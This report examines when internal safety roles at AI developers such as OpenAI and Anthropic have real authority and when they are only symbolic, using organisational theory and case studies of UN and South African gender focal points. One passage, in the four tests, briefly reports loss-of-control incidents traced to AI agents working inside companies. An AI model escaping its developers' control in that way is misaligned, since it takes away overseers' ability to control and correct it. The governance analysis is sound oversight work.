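# Internal safety roles at AI developers: authority, time, resources, and when the role is only symbolic

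## What a designated safety role is, and when it is symbolic

A designated safety role is a person, team or committee that an organisation formally names as responsible for a safety matter. Banks have chief risk officers, and many European companies and public bodies have data protection officers. Developers of the most capable AI systems have such roles too. OpenAI set up a Preparedness team in 2023 to deal with severe risks from its models, and Anthropic created the role of Responsible Scaling Officer in its safety policy.

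In February 2026 OpenAI hired Dylan Scandinaro, who had worked on AI safety at Anthropic, as Head of Preparedness, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI hires Anthropic's Dylan Scandinaro to lead AI safety*. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, expected the two of them to make changes "across our entire company", as quoted in Mint's *'Things to move fast'*. Five months later Johannes Heidecke, the company's head of safety, was leaving, and OpenAI was merging safety and research under a new vice-president, according to Stan (2026), *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits*. Customers, regulators and prospective employees learn from such news who holds a post, but they usually want to know whether the post will change any decision about a model: whether to train a larger one, whether staff may use it inside the company before testing ends, or whether to release it and with what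 restrictions.

Organisations set up these roles in three main ways. A focal point is a staff member who serves, alongside another job, as their unit's contact and advocate for one concern, for instance an engineer on a product team who looks after safety questions there. This costs little and keeps the advocate close to the daily work, but the engineer's manager judges her mainly on the product. A full-time specialist, or a unit of specialists, has time to do the work and build expertise, but is at some distance from the teams whose plans they should influence. A committee brings together senior people from several departments. Its members often have real authority, but they meet only periodically and depend on papers that others prepare.

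A company may do well on one of these and badly on another. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), which grades developers' written policies, gave Anthropic 75 per cent on having an executive risk officer with sufficient resources and 10 per cent on having a committee that advises management on risk. Anthropic's policy at the time promised to ask experts inside and outside the company for feedback, but it did not set up a standing committee. The grades apply to the policy before Anthropic rewrote it in February 2026, and they measure what it promised, not what the officer did.

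### Compute and safety frameworks

Compute is the processing capacity that a company uses to train, test and run AI models, which in practice means time on specialised chips in data centres. Even rich developers have less of it than their staff would like, and a safety experiment on a large model uses chips that could otherwise train or serve a product. A promise of compute can therefore matter as much to a safety research team as a promise of salaries.

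A safety framework is a developer's published policy on which model capabilities trigger which safeguards and who decides. The developer names a dangerous capability, such as help with building a biological weapon, sets a threshold for it and tests each new model against it. If a model crosses the threshold, the policy calls for stronger safeguards. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025) reports that recent models crossed thresholds for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons development, which triggered stronger protections at their developers. The same paper found little evidence that outside checks covered the companies' governance or their compliance with their own frameworks. Outside evaluators such as METR, an independent research organisation, tested particular capabilities and safeguards. At the end of 2025, hardly anyone outside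 the companies could tell whether the officer named in a framework did what the framework said.

### The formal conditions

A formal condition is a feature of a role that someone can write down and check. *Rank* is the holder's place in the hierarchy, and it matters mostly because it determines which meetings the holder attends and who can overrule them. OpenAI's new vice-president has rank. The *reporting line* is the person or body to whom the holder answers, and someone with high rank can still have a poor one. Chen (2026), in *OpenAI's head of safety is reportedly leaving as part of company reorganization*, reported that the executive who replaces the head of safety will be in charge of both research and safety teams. This is a dual role, in which one person holds a safety role together with a job whose aims may conflict with it. If a safety test would delay a research project, the people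 on both sides now answer to the same executive. The merger may also bring safety staff closer to research decisions, so the reporting line alone does not show that the change weakened them.

The *mandate* is the written statement of a role's duties and powers, which the United Nations calls terms of reference. Before the rewrite, Anthropic's policy made the Responsible Scaling Officer "responsible for reducing catastrophic risk", primarily by ensuring that the company designed and implemented the policy well. A good mandate also states the *decision right*, which is whether the holder may advise on a decision, escalate it to someone higher, delay it or veto it. Anthropic's officer was responsible for "approving relevant model training or deployment decisions". A power to approve implies a power to refuse, but the word "relevant" leaves open which decisions reach the officer. *Evaluating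 AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* also found it unclear whether the post belongs to the first line, meaning the managers who take the decisions, or to an independent second line that checks them. If the officer helps draw up a plan and then approves it, the approval is not an independent check.

*Access to information* is the right to see the plans and test results behind a decision early enough to use them. At OpenAI in February 2026, this would have included the evaluation that gave a new coding model a "high" rating for cybersecurity risk, which The Decoder mentions alongside Scandinaro's appointment.

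*Protected time* is a stated share of working hours reserved for the role. It matters most to focal points, who hold the role alongside other duties. The United Nations sets it at 20 per cent for the gender equality focal points in its offices. Published rules of this kind are hard to find at AI developers. OpenAI avoided the problem for its Head of Preparedness by making the post a separate job. For an engineer who is also her team's safety contact, the equivalent would be something like one day a week kept for safety work, even when a launch deadline is close.

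A *dedicated budget* is money, staff or compute reserved for the role, which its holder can use without asking for approval each time. In the best-known AI example, OpenAI pledged in 2023 to give a fifth of the compute it had secured by then to its Superalignment team, which worked on controlling AI systems more capable than people. A team that must apply for compute one experiment at a time has no dedicated budget, even if it gets a lot of compute, because whoever approves the applications also chooses which safety questions the team can study.

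*Dismissal protection* is a rule that forbids an employer to remove or punish someone for carrying out their role. European law gives this protection to data protection officers, but a comparable rule is hard to find in AI developers' own policies. OpenAI, for example, reassigned Aleksander Madry, the first leader of its Preparedness team, to work on AI reasoning. Mint, which reported the move, does not link it to any objection by him, so the case shows only that OpenAI was free to reassign him.

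These conditions depend on one another. A safety officer can make little use of a veto if they learn of a decision only after it is publicly announced. Similarly, a safety team with ample compute has little influence if nobody has to read its findings.

### Why organisations create roles that change nothing

A symbolic role exists on paper, and the organisation shows it to outsiders, but it does not change decisions. Sociologists of organisations have mostly preferred an explanation other than bad faith.

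Meyer and Rowan (1977), in *Institutionalized Organizations*, argued that legitimacy explains why organisations have so much formal structure. Conventional theory, which goes back to Max Weber, held that organisations have departments, posts and rules because these are the most effective way to coordinate complicated work. But researchers kept finding organisations that broke their own rules, left decisions unimplemented and evaluated their work too vaguely to steer it, which suggested that formal structure did little to coordinate work. Laws, professions, public opinion and the courts' notions of negligence together define what a responsible organisation looks like. An organisation that adopts the expected posts gains trust and resources, and so is more likely to survive, whether or not the posts improve its work. The article calls these expectations "myths" because people take them for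 granted without looking at results, though they may be true. In one of the article's examples, organisations incorporate safety professions and programmes once laws, unions and public opinion recognise them.

An organisation that adopts a post for this reason soon runs into trouble, because a general rule fits particular work badly and complying with it takes time. Close inspection would only record the misfit, so the organisation lets its formal structure and its actual practice diverge, which Meyer and Rowan call decoupling. Managers delegate the matter to professionals and stop checking. Goals become vague, or shift to something easier to show. Hospitals, for example, treat patients but ignore information on how many they cure. Inspection becomes a ritual. Staff and outsiders assume that everyone is acting in good faith, and the outsiders also avoid looking closely. Nobody has to lie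 for this to work, and Meyer and Rowan describe the resulting confidence as "in no way fraudulent". They also observe that committed staff often work behind the scenes to make things function.

They expected more decoupling in organizations whose output is difficult to appraise, such as schools, government agencies and research units, than among producers whose output customers can easily evaluate. The work of a safety role is probably difficult to appraise even in a company with a measurable product, because its best result is an accident that does not happen. The article therefore gives a reason to suspect that some safety posts at AI developers are symbolic, but it argues from examples and does not test its propositions on data, so it can't be used to estimate how many.

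Lauren Edelman, a sociologist of law, was more specific about when such posts appear. Her 1992 article *Legal Ambiguity and Symbolic Structures*, summarised in Talking About Organizations' *Organizations and Law*, is about American employers after the Civil Rights Act. The Act prohibited discrimination by race, colour, religion, sex or national origin but did not clearly define discrimination, so employers had to work out for themselves what compliance meant. Edelman identified three features of a law that leave organisations in this position: ambiguous terms, constraints on procedures, and weak enforcement. Employers responded by creating new offices and positions, and responses that survived or escaped legal challenge tended to spread to other firms. An AI law that required developers to appoint a responsible person without defining that person's powers would have at least the first of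 these features.

In 1999 Edelman and two co-authors examined how courts treated internal grievance procedures. Employers had set up these procedures to shield themselves from liability, with little regard to whether they reduced discrimination. Some judges came to treat the existence of a procedure as evidence of reasonable effort, while others disagreed and held the employer liable anyway. Where courts accept that evidence, an employer has little legal reason to make the procedure work, and firms that copy the procedure have even less.

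In these accounts, the organisation does not do what it has announced. Bromley and Powell (2012), in *From Smoke and Mirrors to Walking the Talk*, distinguished this failure, policy-practice decoupling, from a second, means-ends decoupling. In the first, a company names a safety officer and then sends her no files. In the second, the company carries out its policy, but the policy does not serve its aim. For example, the officer reads every file and signs every form, but the tests in the files fail to measure the danger. Bromley and Powell wrote amid growing demands for accountability and transparency, which press organisations to bring practice into line with policy. Such pressure may well correct the first failure but not the second, since an auditor can confirm a signature far more easily than its effect on anyone's safety. Similarly, the formal conditions of time, money and access help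 an officer carry out her mandate but cannot make up for a mandate that aims at the wrong thing.

A symbolic safety role can gain substance later. Kelly and Dobbin's *How Affirmative Action Became Diversity Management* traces American employers' response to antidiscrimination law from 1961 to 1996. During the 1970s, active federal enforcement and unclear compliance rules led employers to hire equal-opportunity specialists. When the Reagan administration curtailed enforcement in the early 1980s, purely ceremonial programmes should have withered. These programmes survived because the specialists had come to advocate for them inside the firms. The same could happen at an AI developer. A safety lead with a published mandate can ask for a test report and cite the mandate if a product team refuses, and employees, journalists or a court can quote the same text.

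However, a role can survive without having influence. The programmes that Kelly and Dobbin studied became diversity management over time, and their persistence does not show that employers hired or promoted differently. If a title comes with a stated duty, its holder can cite that duty when making demands. A title alone gives no such grounds, and may reduce the pressure that would otherwise have produced a stronger role. A role can also gain or lose substance over the years, so any judgement of it applies only to a particular period.

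### Four tests of a symbolic role

Four observable criteria help distinguish a symbolic role from an effective one, whether the role is a focal point in a government ministry or a safety lead at an AI developer. They mainly detect policy-practice decoupling, in which an organization doesn't follow its stated policy. A role could meet all four even if the company's safety tests measure the wrong danger.

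1. *Does the holder see decisions before the company takes them?* Dates usually settle this: when the holder received the file, and when the company committed itself. At AI developers the public release is often not the first decision that counts. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) describes tens of thousands of AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own, at work inside the companies at any given time, and places the real frontier of capability there. It also traces the first real-world loss-of-control incidents, all of them limited in extent, to this internal use. A holder whose review begins at release arrives after some of the riskiest decisions.

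2. *Has a decision ever changed because of the role?* A delayed launch would count, and so would an added safeguard or a cancelled training run, provided that someone can trace it to the holder. Silence is harder to read. Companies seldom publish their internal disputes, and a team that expects an objection may change its plan before anyone raises one. One well-documented case therefore says more in a role's favour than the absence of cases says against it.

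3. *Does the holder receive the promised resources?* The test needs a promise definite enough to break, with an amount and a date. Anthropic's earlier policy gave its officer the duty of overseeing "the allocation of sufficient resources", and with no figure attached an outsider could hardly show that the company had fallen short.

4. *What happens to a holder who objects?* The company may change its plan, or overrule the objection with reasons and leave the holder in place, or move the holder elsewhere. A resignation alone is poor evidence, because people also leave for better pay, for a rival or from exhaustion. The useful record begins with the objection itself and runs on through the company's answer to what became of the person who made it.

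## Gender focal points in the United Nations

The United Nations has detailed written rules for its gender focal points, who work on gender equality in their offices alongside their ordinary jobs. The rules cover rank, working time, budget and access to information, and UN bodies rate themselves every year on how well they follow some of these rules. The UN is therefore a useful example of an organisation that has written down most of the formal conditions for such a role.

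The term "gender focal point" covers two functions. A parity focal point deals with the UN's own workforce: how many women and men hold posts at each grade, whether recruitment is fair, and whether working conditions make women leave. A programme focal point deals with the UN's work for others. For example, when an office plans to rebuild a town's water supply, the focal point might ask who fetches the water and whether the planners have talked to them. The UN calls this gender mainstreaming.

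Parity focal points and programme focal points are governed by different rules. The Secretary-General's bulletin ST/SGB/2023/3 applies to parity focal points in the Secretariat, the UN's central administration. Indicator 11 of UN-SWAP, a system-wide action plan on gender equality, sets standards mainly for programme focal points and covers agencies such as UNICEF as well as the Secretariat. UN Women, the UN body for gender equality, coordinates both kinds of focal point. According to UN Women's *Gender Architecture Mapping & Costing Study* (2022), most entities (the UN's word for its departments, agencies and funds) separate the two functions and place parity in human resources. In a small entity, one person may do both jobs, and if that person works in human resources, they have little chance to influence programmes.

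### The 2023 bulletin

Secretary-General António Guterres issued the United Nations' *Gender Focal Points in the Secretariat* (2023) to replace a 2008 bulletin. It makes the head of each entity responsible for gender balance there and requires them to appoint a focal point and at least one alternate from staff who volunteer.

Focal points "should normally" hold grade P-4 or above. P-4 is the UN's second-highest professional grade, below P-5 and the two director grades, D-1 and D-2. A P-4 is therefore an experienced specialist who can question a recruiting manager without much awkwardness but ranks some way below the head of a department. Large entities may have several focal points, and small ones may appoint a qualified member of the General Service, the category for mostly clerical and support staff.

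The head must ensure that focal points can give "sufficient time" to the role, which the bulletin says is normally 20 per cent of official working time, or one day in a five-day week. The head must also tell them how much time they have and ensure that their workplan reflects it. The workplan sets out what a staff member is supposed to do in the year, so if it omits the role, a supervisor can treat time spent on gender balance as time taken from assigned work.

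The clause on money is weaker and falls short of a dedicated budget. Heads must ensure that their proposed programme budgets include sufficient resources for the role, but the bulletin gives no figure, and the duty covers only the budget they propose.

The text's strongest provisions cover access to information. Focal points must hear of upcoming recruitments "as early as possible". They have a right to all the information they need, including statistics on gender balance and news of forthcoming vacancies, and a right to meet human resources staff and senior managers. If followed, these rules let focal points learn of a decision before the entity makes it.

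The focal points can use the information only to give advice, and they cannot stop an appointment. They can review the long list of applicants "where feasible" and attend interview panels "if possible", where they give their view on whether the interviews were gender-sensitive.

The bulletin bars staff representatives and anyone who works in the head's immediate office from serving as focal points, to keep the focal points' advice impartial. A focal point who also votes on a central review body, a panel that checks staff selections, must withdraw when it considers cases from their own entity. Focal points' independence is still limited because the head appoints them, sets their time for the role and proposes its funding.

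Focal points also send annual updates on their ability to do the job, "particularly with regard to time and resource allocation", to the Office of the Focal Point for Women. The office is part of UN Women and so outside most focal points' own entities. This is sensible because focal points know best whether they get the promised day, and they report to someone other than the manager who promised it. But the bulletin sets no consequence for a bad report and does not require anyone to publish the updates. It also has no rule against removing a focal point, so someone who reports that the head has given them no time still depends on that head to stay in the role.

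### What one day a week would amount to

*Account, Recommit, Resource* (Petkanas, Pehrman and Sasaki, 2024) puts the network of parity focal points at more than 650 people, up from 25 in 2017. If each of them had 20 per cent of their time for the role, that would equal 130 full-time posts (650 × 0.2). The UN's full-time gender units had about six people on average when UN Women surveyed them, so this would be enough to staff more than twenty such units.

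The 650 focal points work across the whole UN system, but the bulletin's 20 per cent time rule applies only to the Secretariat. The figure of 130 would therefore hold only if every entity adopted the rule, and most entities outside the Secretariat may not have promised their parity focal points that time.

Petkanas and colleagues raise a larger doubt in the same document when they write that focal points carry out their responsibilities "in addition to their regular work". The phrase could mean only that focal points also have another job, which is true of all of them, or it could mean that nobody has reduced that other job. In the second case, the focal point either works longer hours or does less for gender balance than the rule assumes, and most of the 130 posts exist only as a calculation. All three writers work in the office that coordinates the network, so I give their description some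 weight, although they wrote it as background to a meeting and had not audited anyone's hours. Workplans could settle the question, but only if they show which duties the supervisor removed as well as the one he or she added.

### Indicator 11 and its 20 per cent

Each entity rates itself on every UN-SWAP indicator as "missing", "approaches", "meets" or "exceeds" requirements, or declares the indicator not applicable (UN Women, 2025). It reports the results to UN Women once a year.

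The third version of the scheme, UN-SWAP 3.0, raised the standard for indicator 11. The table lists the indicator's requirements from UN Women's *UN-SWAP 3.0 Framework & Technical Guidance* (2024).

| Requirement | Approaches | Meets | Exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rank of focal points | P-4 or above | P-4 or above | P-5 or above |
| Written terms of reference, gender expertise and 20 per cent of time | Yes | Yes | Yes |
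| Standards for gender staffing, training and deployment | No | Established | Implemented |
| Gender unit with full funding under an agreed formula | No | Yes | Yes |
| Specific funds for gender staff and the focal point network | No | No | Yes |
| Effective use of a roster of gender experts | No | No | Yes |

Under the previous version, an entity met the indicator if its focal points satisfied the conditions and it had a fully resourced gender unit. An entity now also needs staffing standards and a funding formula. Focal points alone, even if they satisfy every condition on rank, time and mandate, qualify an entity only for the "approaches" rating. UN Women evidently doubts that part-time advocates can do much without full-time specialists. An entity too small for a gender unit can still meet the indicator if it shows that its arrangements work well and have adequate resources.

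The conditions on rank and time are looser than they look in the table. UN Women's *UN SWAP 3.0* requires only one focal point at P-4 and allows the others to come from any professional grade. It also allows an entity to reach the 20 per cent by combining several people's time. Five colleagues who each give 4 per cent, or a little over an hour and a half a week, would comply, even if four of them were junior.

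The difference is large in a big network. The entities in the 2022 study had 61 focal points on average, who would supply about twelve full-time posts at 20 per cent each, but only a fifth of one post if they shared the 20 per cent. The guidance sets no limit on how many people may share it. UN Women allows sharing so that focal points who do the work on top of other duties can rotate or split the burden. But protected time is supposed to give focal points enough time for the work, and one who has an hour and a half cannot read many project plans.

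Some entities require more. In 2023 the UN refugee agency, UNHCR, presented over 200 focal points with terms of reference that require them to spend at least 20 per cent of their time on gender equality. If all of them do so, their combined time equals about forty full-time posts.

### How many entities comply

By their own ratings, most UN entities now meet the older standard. UN Women's *UN-SWAP System-wide performance on GEWE* (2025) shows that 32 of 66 reporting entities (about 48 per cent) met or exceeded indicator 11 in 2018, compared with 57 of 75 (76 per cent) in 2024. According to UN Women, the reporting entities make up 96 per cent of all UN entities.

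Sixteen of the 57 entities exceeded the requirements, up from seven in 2018. UN Women also reports that the same sixteen set aside funds for their focal points to meet and exchange experience. Both counts probably come from the single rating "exceeds". If so, both would leave out an entity with a well-funded network but no focal point at P-5.

These ratings cannot be carried over to the new standard, UN-SWAP 3.0. Entities had to submit their 2025 reports under it by 22 January 2026, according to UN Women's *UN-SWAP 3.0 framework and technical guidance* (2025). UN Women's *From Reporting to Impact* (2025) describes 2026 and 2027 as a transition period. Entities are now required to have standards for gender staffing, but 64 per cent had none when UN Women ran its earlier survey. An entity that met the indicator in 2024 could therefore drop to "approaches" without having changed anything.

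A more basic problem is that the rating rests mostly on documents. As evidence for indicator 11, UN Women suggests that entities attach terms of reference, an organisation chart, the gender unit's budget and minutes of focal points' meetings, but not a record of the hours focal points worked. Internal auditors could look further, since UN-SWAP's separate indicator on auditing requires them to examine periodically how the entity carries out its gender policy, and this examination "might include" a validation of the UN-SWAP reports. An entity can therefore rate itself as meeting the time requirement without anyone having checked whether focal points have that time in practice.

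### What UN Women found when it asked for details

In 2020 and 2021, UN Women tried to find out where gender staff are placed in the UN and what they cost. It ran two surveys, then held interviews at some of the larger entities. Forty-nine entities answered and seventeen did not. Those with good UN-SWAP ratings were more likely to answer, so the results probably make the system look better than it is.

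UN Women asked basic questions about cost, such as how many staff an entity had, how many of them worked on gender, and what each group cost. No entity could answer all eight key questions, and more than 60 per cent answered five or fewer. Only thirteen entities, or 27 per cent, could produce an organisation chart that showed where the gender staff were. The survey took place during the pandemic, definitions varied between entities, and one respondent complained that finance colleagues were on holiday or too busy to help. A missing answer therefore does not show that there was no money, though it does suggest that nobody in the entity regularly needed the number.

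UN entities could not identify all their gender focal points, say how many they had, or say what their time cost, partly because the people in the role rotate often. The World Food Programme, for example, had a large network with such quick turnover that headquarters could not stay in close contact with it. Most entities said that only some of their focal points had terms of reference. UN Women also found that offices often assigned the role as a voluntary addition to a person's existing work.

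Yet in early 2022, 45 entities, or 63 per cent, rated themselves as meeting or exceeding indicator 11, which requires focal points to have terms of reference and 20 per cent of their working time for the role. Practice may have improved between the survey and the ratings, and one or two well-placed focal points may have been enough to satisfy the indicator. Still, an entity that cannot list its focal points probably does not know how they spend their time. UN Women estimated that focal points gave 25 per cent of their time on average, more than the standard requires, but this estimate deserves little weight if the entities could not say who held the role.

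UN Women also asked how often gender staff took part in key decisions, on a scale from "not at all" to "always". A third of respondents reported no or only occasional involvement. The question covered all gender staff, including full-time specialists, and part-time focal points may well be involved less often.

UN Women's findings on access to leadership are somewhat inconsistent. UN Women reports that twenty entities, more than 40 per cent, named the seniority of gender staff or their access to leadership as central to a gender unit's authority. Two pages later it says that entities did not often name access to leadership as the main source of authority, at least in the initial survey, although several called it instrumental in later interviews. The conflict may be smaller than it looks if most of the twenty entities meant seniority, but UN Women doesn't separate the two. All of these results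 are self-reports of what people in the entities believed gave them influence. UN Women did not test whether programmes or policies came out differently where gender staff had better access.

### More subjects, the same day

The time or staff promised for a role covers less of the work if the role grows. Nearly 40 per cent of the entities in the 2022 study had extended their gender units' work to other groups, such as people with disabilities or indigenous communities, mostly without adding resources in proportion. One respondent, whose unit was about to take on youth, ageing, race and several other themes, called the new scope "more than overwhelming".

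The trend continued after the study. UN Women counted 20 entities that had expanded the remit of their gender units in 2022 and 29 in 2024. Twenty-two units now cover LGBTQI+ issues and eighteen cover disability. These additions may be good for the people concerned, and a single unit can make sense where someone faces several kinds of discrimination at once. But each addition leaves a part-time focal point with less time for each issue. A focal point who has one day a week for gender, and must fit disability and youth into the same day, has about a third of a day for each.

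UN Women's *Methodology for upgrading UN-SWAP 3.0 Performance Indicators* records concerns that the "constant assignment of new portfolios" to units and focal points diluted attention to gender equality. Member states took up the point in a 2024 Economic and Social Council resolution, which called for dedicated resources that other themes do not dilute. Under the new version of indicator 11, entities report whether the remit has grown and whether money and staff have grown with it, but their answers do not affect the rating.

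### Junior grades and unrewarded work

The UN insists on senior gender focal points, as South Africa does for its own gender focal persons, because the role usually went to junior staff. UN Women writes that focal points have often been the most junior women on the staff. Reviews have frequently treated this as a sign that the organisation lacks commitment. For an overview, UN Women cites *Mainstreaming gender: a road to results or a road to nowhere*, an evaluation synthesis that the African Development Bank published in 2011. A junior focal point may not be in the meetings where managers settle a programme, and if she is, she has to criticise people who decide on her next contract.

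A P-5 who manages a large programme can speak with more authority than a junior colleague but may have less time to read the files. This is one reason to require that a focal point have both rank and time. The rule that lets one senior focal point qualify a whole network is unfortunate for the same reason, since an entity can satisfy it with a P-4 who holds the role in name while junior colleagues do the work.

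UN Women advises supervisors to support the focal point's time allocation formally, record it in the appraisal system and consider it for promotion, but the indicator does not require any of this. One respondent to the 2022 study had become acting focal point for gender in human resources after a supervisor retired. The role was added to the respondent's normal work, did not appear in their job description and took up "very little" of their appraisal. The respondent asked UN Women for examples of agencies with official resources for the function, to use as an argument within their own agency.

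It is only one case, but the incentives behind it are probably common. In 2024, 67 entities included gender equality in the values and competencies on which they assess staff, while 21 had a system to recognise excellent work on it, up from 13 in 2018. The organisers of the 2024 meeting of parity focal points honoured over 20 people. Counting the work towards promotion would give the other 600 or so a better reason to do it than such honours do.

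Some organisations no longer rely on a single focal point. The UN Development Programme (UNDP) divides the function among the members of a team that reports to a senior manager. At the UN's human rights office, "gender facilitators" assist the senior managers in charge of developing programmes. UNICEF requires a full-time gender specialist at P-4 or P-5 level in every country office with a budget over 20 million dollars, and lets smaller offices choose between a focal point and sharing a specialist with other countries. This rule implies that a focal point is a substitute for a specialist, acceptable only in offices that cannot afford one.

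### Close to the head or close to the money

Entities also have to decide where to put their gender staff. UN Women's 2022 study described two good positions, each with a drawback.

Gender staff in the front office report to the head of the entity or the chief of staff. They learn early what the leadership intends and can influence policy for the whole organisation. But front offices are not "spending units", so these staff usually have no budget line and cannot fund good ideas from focal points in country offices. Gender staff in a programme division have at least one funded programme of their own. They can use it to fund small projects through the focal points, which also gives colleagues a reason to cooperate. However, there is a programme director between them and the head of the entity.

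Some entities have tried to give their gender units both a place in the front office and money. Several gender units in front offices were setting up thematic funds to channel money to focal points in other departments. In 2022, the World Health Organization made its gender team a full department within the Director-General's office and gave it more staff. This suggests that front offices lack money because of an accounting habit, which a determined head can change.

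UN Women now recommends placing gender units as high as possible in the hierarchy, with a direct connection to the executive office. The bulletin on parity focal points, by contrast, excludes staff of the head's immediate office. The difference makes sense given what each role is for. A gender unit contributes to decisions by trying to persuade the leadership to plan programmes differently, so being close helps. A parity focal point checks and comments on recruitment for which the head is responsible. Closeness can compromise that role, because a member of the head's own staff would find it awkward to say that an interview had been unfair.

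Under UN-SWAP 3.0's indicator on leadership, an entity must either let the head of its gender unit attend senior management meetings, as relevant, or give that person a direct reporting line to senior leadership to meet requirements. To exceed them, it must do both. Either arrangement can give a gender unit in a programme division access to senior leadership while the unit keeps its budget. However, only the head of the unit has this access. Focal points, who usually do not report to the gender unit, benefit only if someone passes on what they have noticed.

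### The rise in women's share of posts

Women's representation at the UN improved while the network of parity focal points grew. Sima Bahous, the executive director of UN Women, told the focal points' 2024 meeting that the number of entities with gender parity had risen from 5 in 2017 to 28. At the same meeting, Courtenay Rattray, the Secretary-General's chef de cabinet, said women's share was 47.9 per cent across the UN and 49.5 per cent among international professionals. The United Nations (2025) reported that between the end of 2021 and the end of 2023, women's share rose from 47.0 to 48.8 per cent in the professional and higher categories and from 45.8 to 46.7 per cent across all categories.

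Too much else changed at the same time to credit the 650 focal points. Guterres made parity a personal priority when he took office in 2017 and launched a strategy with targets. More than 90 entities wrote action plans. The UN introduced temporary special measures and a new parental leave policy, and it allowed staff to apply for higher-level posts than before. From 2021, a public dashboard showed which entities lagged.

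The UN reached parity among Under-Secretaries-General and Assistant Secretaries-General, and has kept it among its resident coordinators since 2020. As Rattray noted, these posts fall under the purview of the Secretary-General. Parity came there because the person with the power to decide wanted it, which suggests that the focal points, who can only advise, were not the main cause. Directors' posts, traditionally male-dominated fields and field missions still lag behind, and many different managers do the hiring there. In these areas, an adviser with early access to vacancies could make the most difference, or the lack of a veto could matter most.

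The direction of influence is uncertain too. A head who cares about parity is likely to appoint good focal points, give them their day a week and also hire more women, so the women's share would rise even if the focal points did nothing. Separating the focal points' effect from the head's would require comparing entities with similar leadership and vacancies, some of which gave their focal points the promised time and some of which did not. Such a comparison could start with the annual updates on time and resources that the bulletin requires.

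## Gender focal persons in South Africa, Uganda and Rwanda

Since 2000, the South African government has expected every department to have a gender focal person or gender unit. The work resembles that of the UN's programme focal points, but South Africa expects a director, which is a management post, while the UN asks for an experienced specialist at P-4. A state commission examined these posts in 2013 and again in 2022/23, so we can see what happened to a written rule about rank over ten years.

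### The framework of 2000

*South Africa's National Policy Framework for Women's Empowerment and Gender Equality* requires departments to set up a gender unit or focal point to review policies and projects for their effects on women and men, bring gender into strategic planning, coordinate training and monitor programmes. The framework came from the Office on the Status of Women, which coordinated gender policy from within the Presidency.

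A director is in the middle of the management ranks of the South African public service, above assistant directors and deputy directors but below chief directors and deputy directors-general. The director-general runs the department and is responsible for all its functions. A director who wants to change a departmental plan must still persuade people of higher rank, but is more likely than an assistant director to attend the meetings where the plan is discussed. The Office also wanted focal persons to work in the director-general's office, where they would have easy access to every programme and the officials in charge of it.

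It is less clear how binding this was. Departments "will be required" to have a gender unit or focal point, but the framework only recommends the director's rank and the place in the director-general's office. The executive summary calls the framework "not prescriptive" in one passage and "prescriptive on minimum standards" in another. The commission that later examined the posts treated the rank as an obligation, but a director-general who preferred a cheaper appointment could cite the text to argue that it was optional.

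The Office on the Status of Women provided no separate money for the posts either, so departments had to pay for gender work from their existing budgets by changing priorities and finding savings. Focal persons answered to their own minister and director-general, and also to the Office on the delivery of the gender programme. But the Office oversaw only the programme's quality, while departments kept control of the focal persons' daily work. The Office's table of indicators for focal points included training, data and monitoring but not rank.

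### Two studies, ten years apart

The Commission for Gender Equality's *Assessing the Effectiveness of Gender Focal Persons in South Africa* (2023) reports a follow-up study and summarises the original one from 2013. The Commission is an independent body under South Africa's constitution. In the 2013 study, it sent an opinion survey to 176 national and provincial departments and 28 district and metropolitan municipalities, and interviewed focal persons and their supervisors in ten departments.

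It found that departments generally appointed focal persons below the rank of director, put them in units with unrelated duties and were unlikely to give them a budget. Respondents thought focal persons were good at coordination, liaison and running events but had little influence on departmental decisions. These opinions came from people who strongly wanted the posts kept and given more authority, so they had a reason to stress what was lacking. Still, people who only wanted more resources would have had little reason to distinguish so clearly between running events and influencing decisions.

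For the 2022/23 follow-up, the Commission for Gender Equality wrote to 41 national departments and all nine provinces, and approached metropolitan municipalities through the provinces. It lists completed questionnaires from only 28 bodies: 19 national, seven provincial and two municipal. It also interviewed officials from eight national departments, one province and two municipalities, and some of its own staff who work with focal persons.

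Some bodies did not take part because they thought it was pointless. Bodies that neglect the role probably had the least reason to reply, so the results may be too favourable. The numbers are also rough, since 36 respondents answered the budget question but the Commission lists only 28 bodies, and its findings mention several departments missing from the list.

About 71 per cent of respondents said they had a focal person or unit. The National Treasury and the premier's office in Mpumalanga province had neither a focal person nor an alternative arrangement.

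Most focal persons still ranked below director, with 33 per cent at assistant director and 30 per cent at deputy director. Another 19 per cent were directors, 11 per cent chief directors and 7 per cent deputy directors-general. The Commission for Gender Equality counts only the 19 per cent as complying, but it describes the rule as requiring a director or someone more senior, so the correct figure is 37 per cent. A government review in 2019 had found 23 per cent at director level, but the samples are too small for the difference from 19 per cent to mean much. The follow-up gives no percentage for 2013. It bases its conclusion that there had been "little to no progress" on hearing the same complaints again, so rank may have improved modestly.

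Sixty-four per cent of respondents said that nobody from the gender unit sat on an influential executive body. The remaining 36 per cent is close to the share of focal persons at director level or above, but the Commission does not report whether these were the same units.

About 78 per cent of units had five people or fewer, and 92 per cent of respondents said they needed more staff. The Commission infers from vacancies in 44 per cent of units that only just over half of the staff capacity was in place. That doesn't follow, because a unit with one of its six posts vacant counts the same as a unit with no staff at all.

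Of the 36 respondents, 28 called their budget insufficient, and 72 per cent of departments could not say how much their unit received. One official described an unofficial "shadow budget" for gender work, which the department could easily divert to other things. Later formal funding for the work would depend on the unit's success that year. A few departments said they had enough money but could not get staff to take part in gender activities.

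The problems varied between departments, as the examples in the table show.

| Body | What respondents reported |
|---|---|
| Statistics South Africa | Vacancies for an assistant director and a deputy director |
| Nelson Mandela Bay municipality | Two people cover women, gender, youth and disability |
| Department of Tourism | No part in strategic planning; diversity and disability work as well |
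| Department of Sports, Arts and Culture | Too few staff and too little money; programmes depend on outside partners |
| National School of Government | No separate funds; also disability, youth, change management and events |
| Department of Public Enterprises | Limited budget; also employee wellness and ethics |
| Department of Agriculture | Many events to organise instead of core gender work |

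Two-thirds of respondents said that their units had duties unrelated to gender. The researchers noticed that some who said otherwise had listed youth, disability or events work elsewhere in the questionnaire, so the true share is higher. Promotion to director would not by itself give focal persons more time, as with senior focal points at the UN.

### Where the role worked better

A few respondents described better access. The Department of Water and Sanitation's gender office worked under a deputy director-general, and its respondent said this helped bring its concerns to attention at every level. In another national department, the minister had opened executive meetings to chief directors, which gave the focal person more opportunity to engage. The respondent pointed out that the minister had done this voluntarily and a successor could end it.

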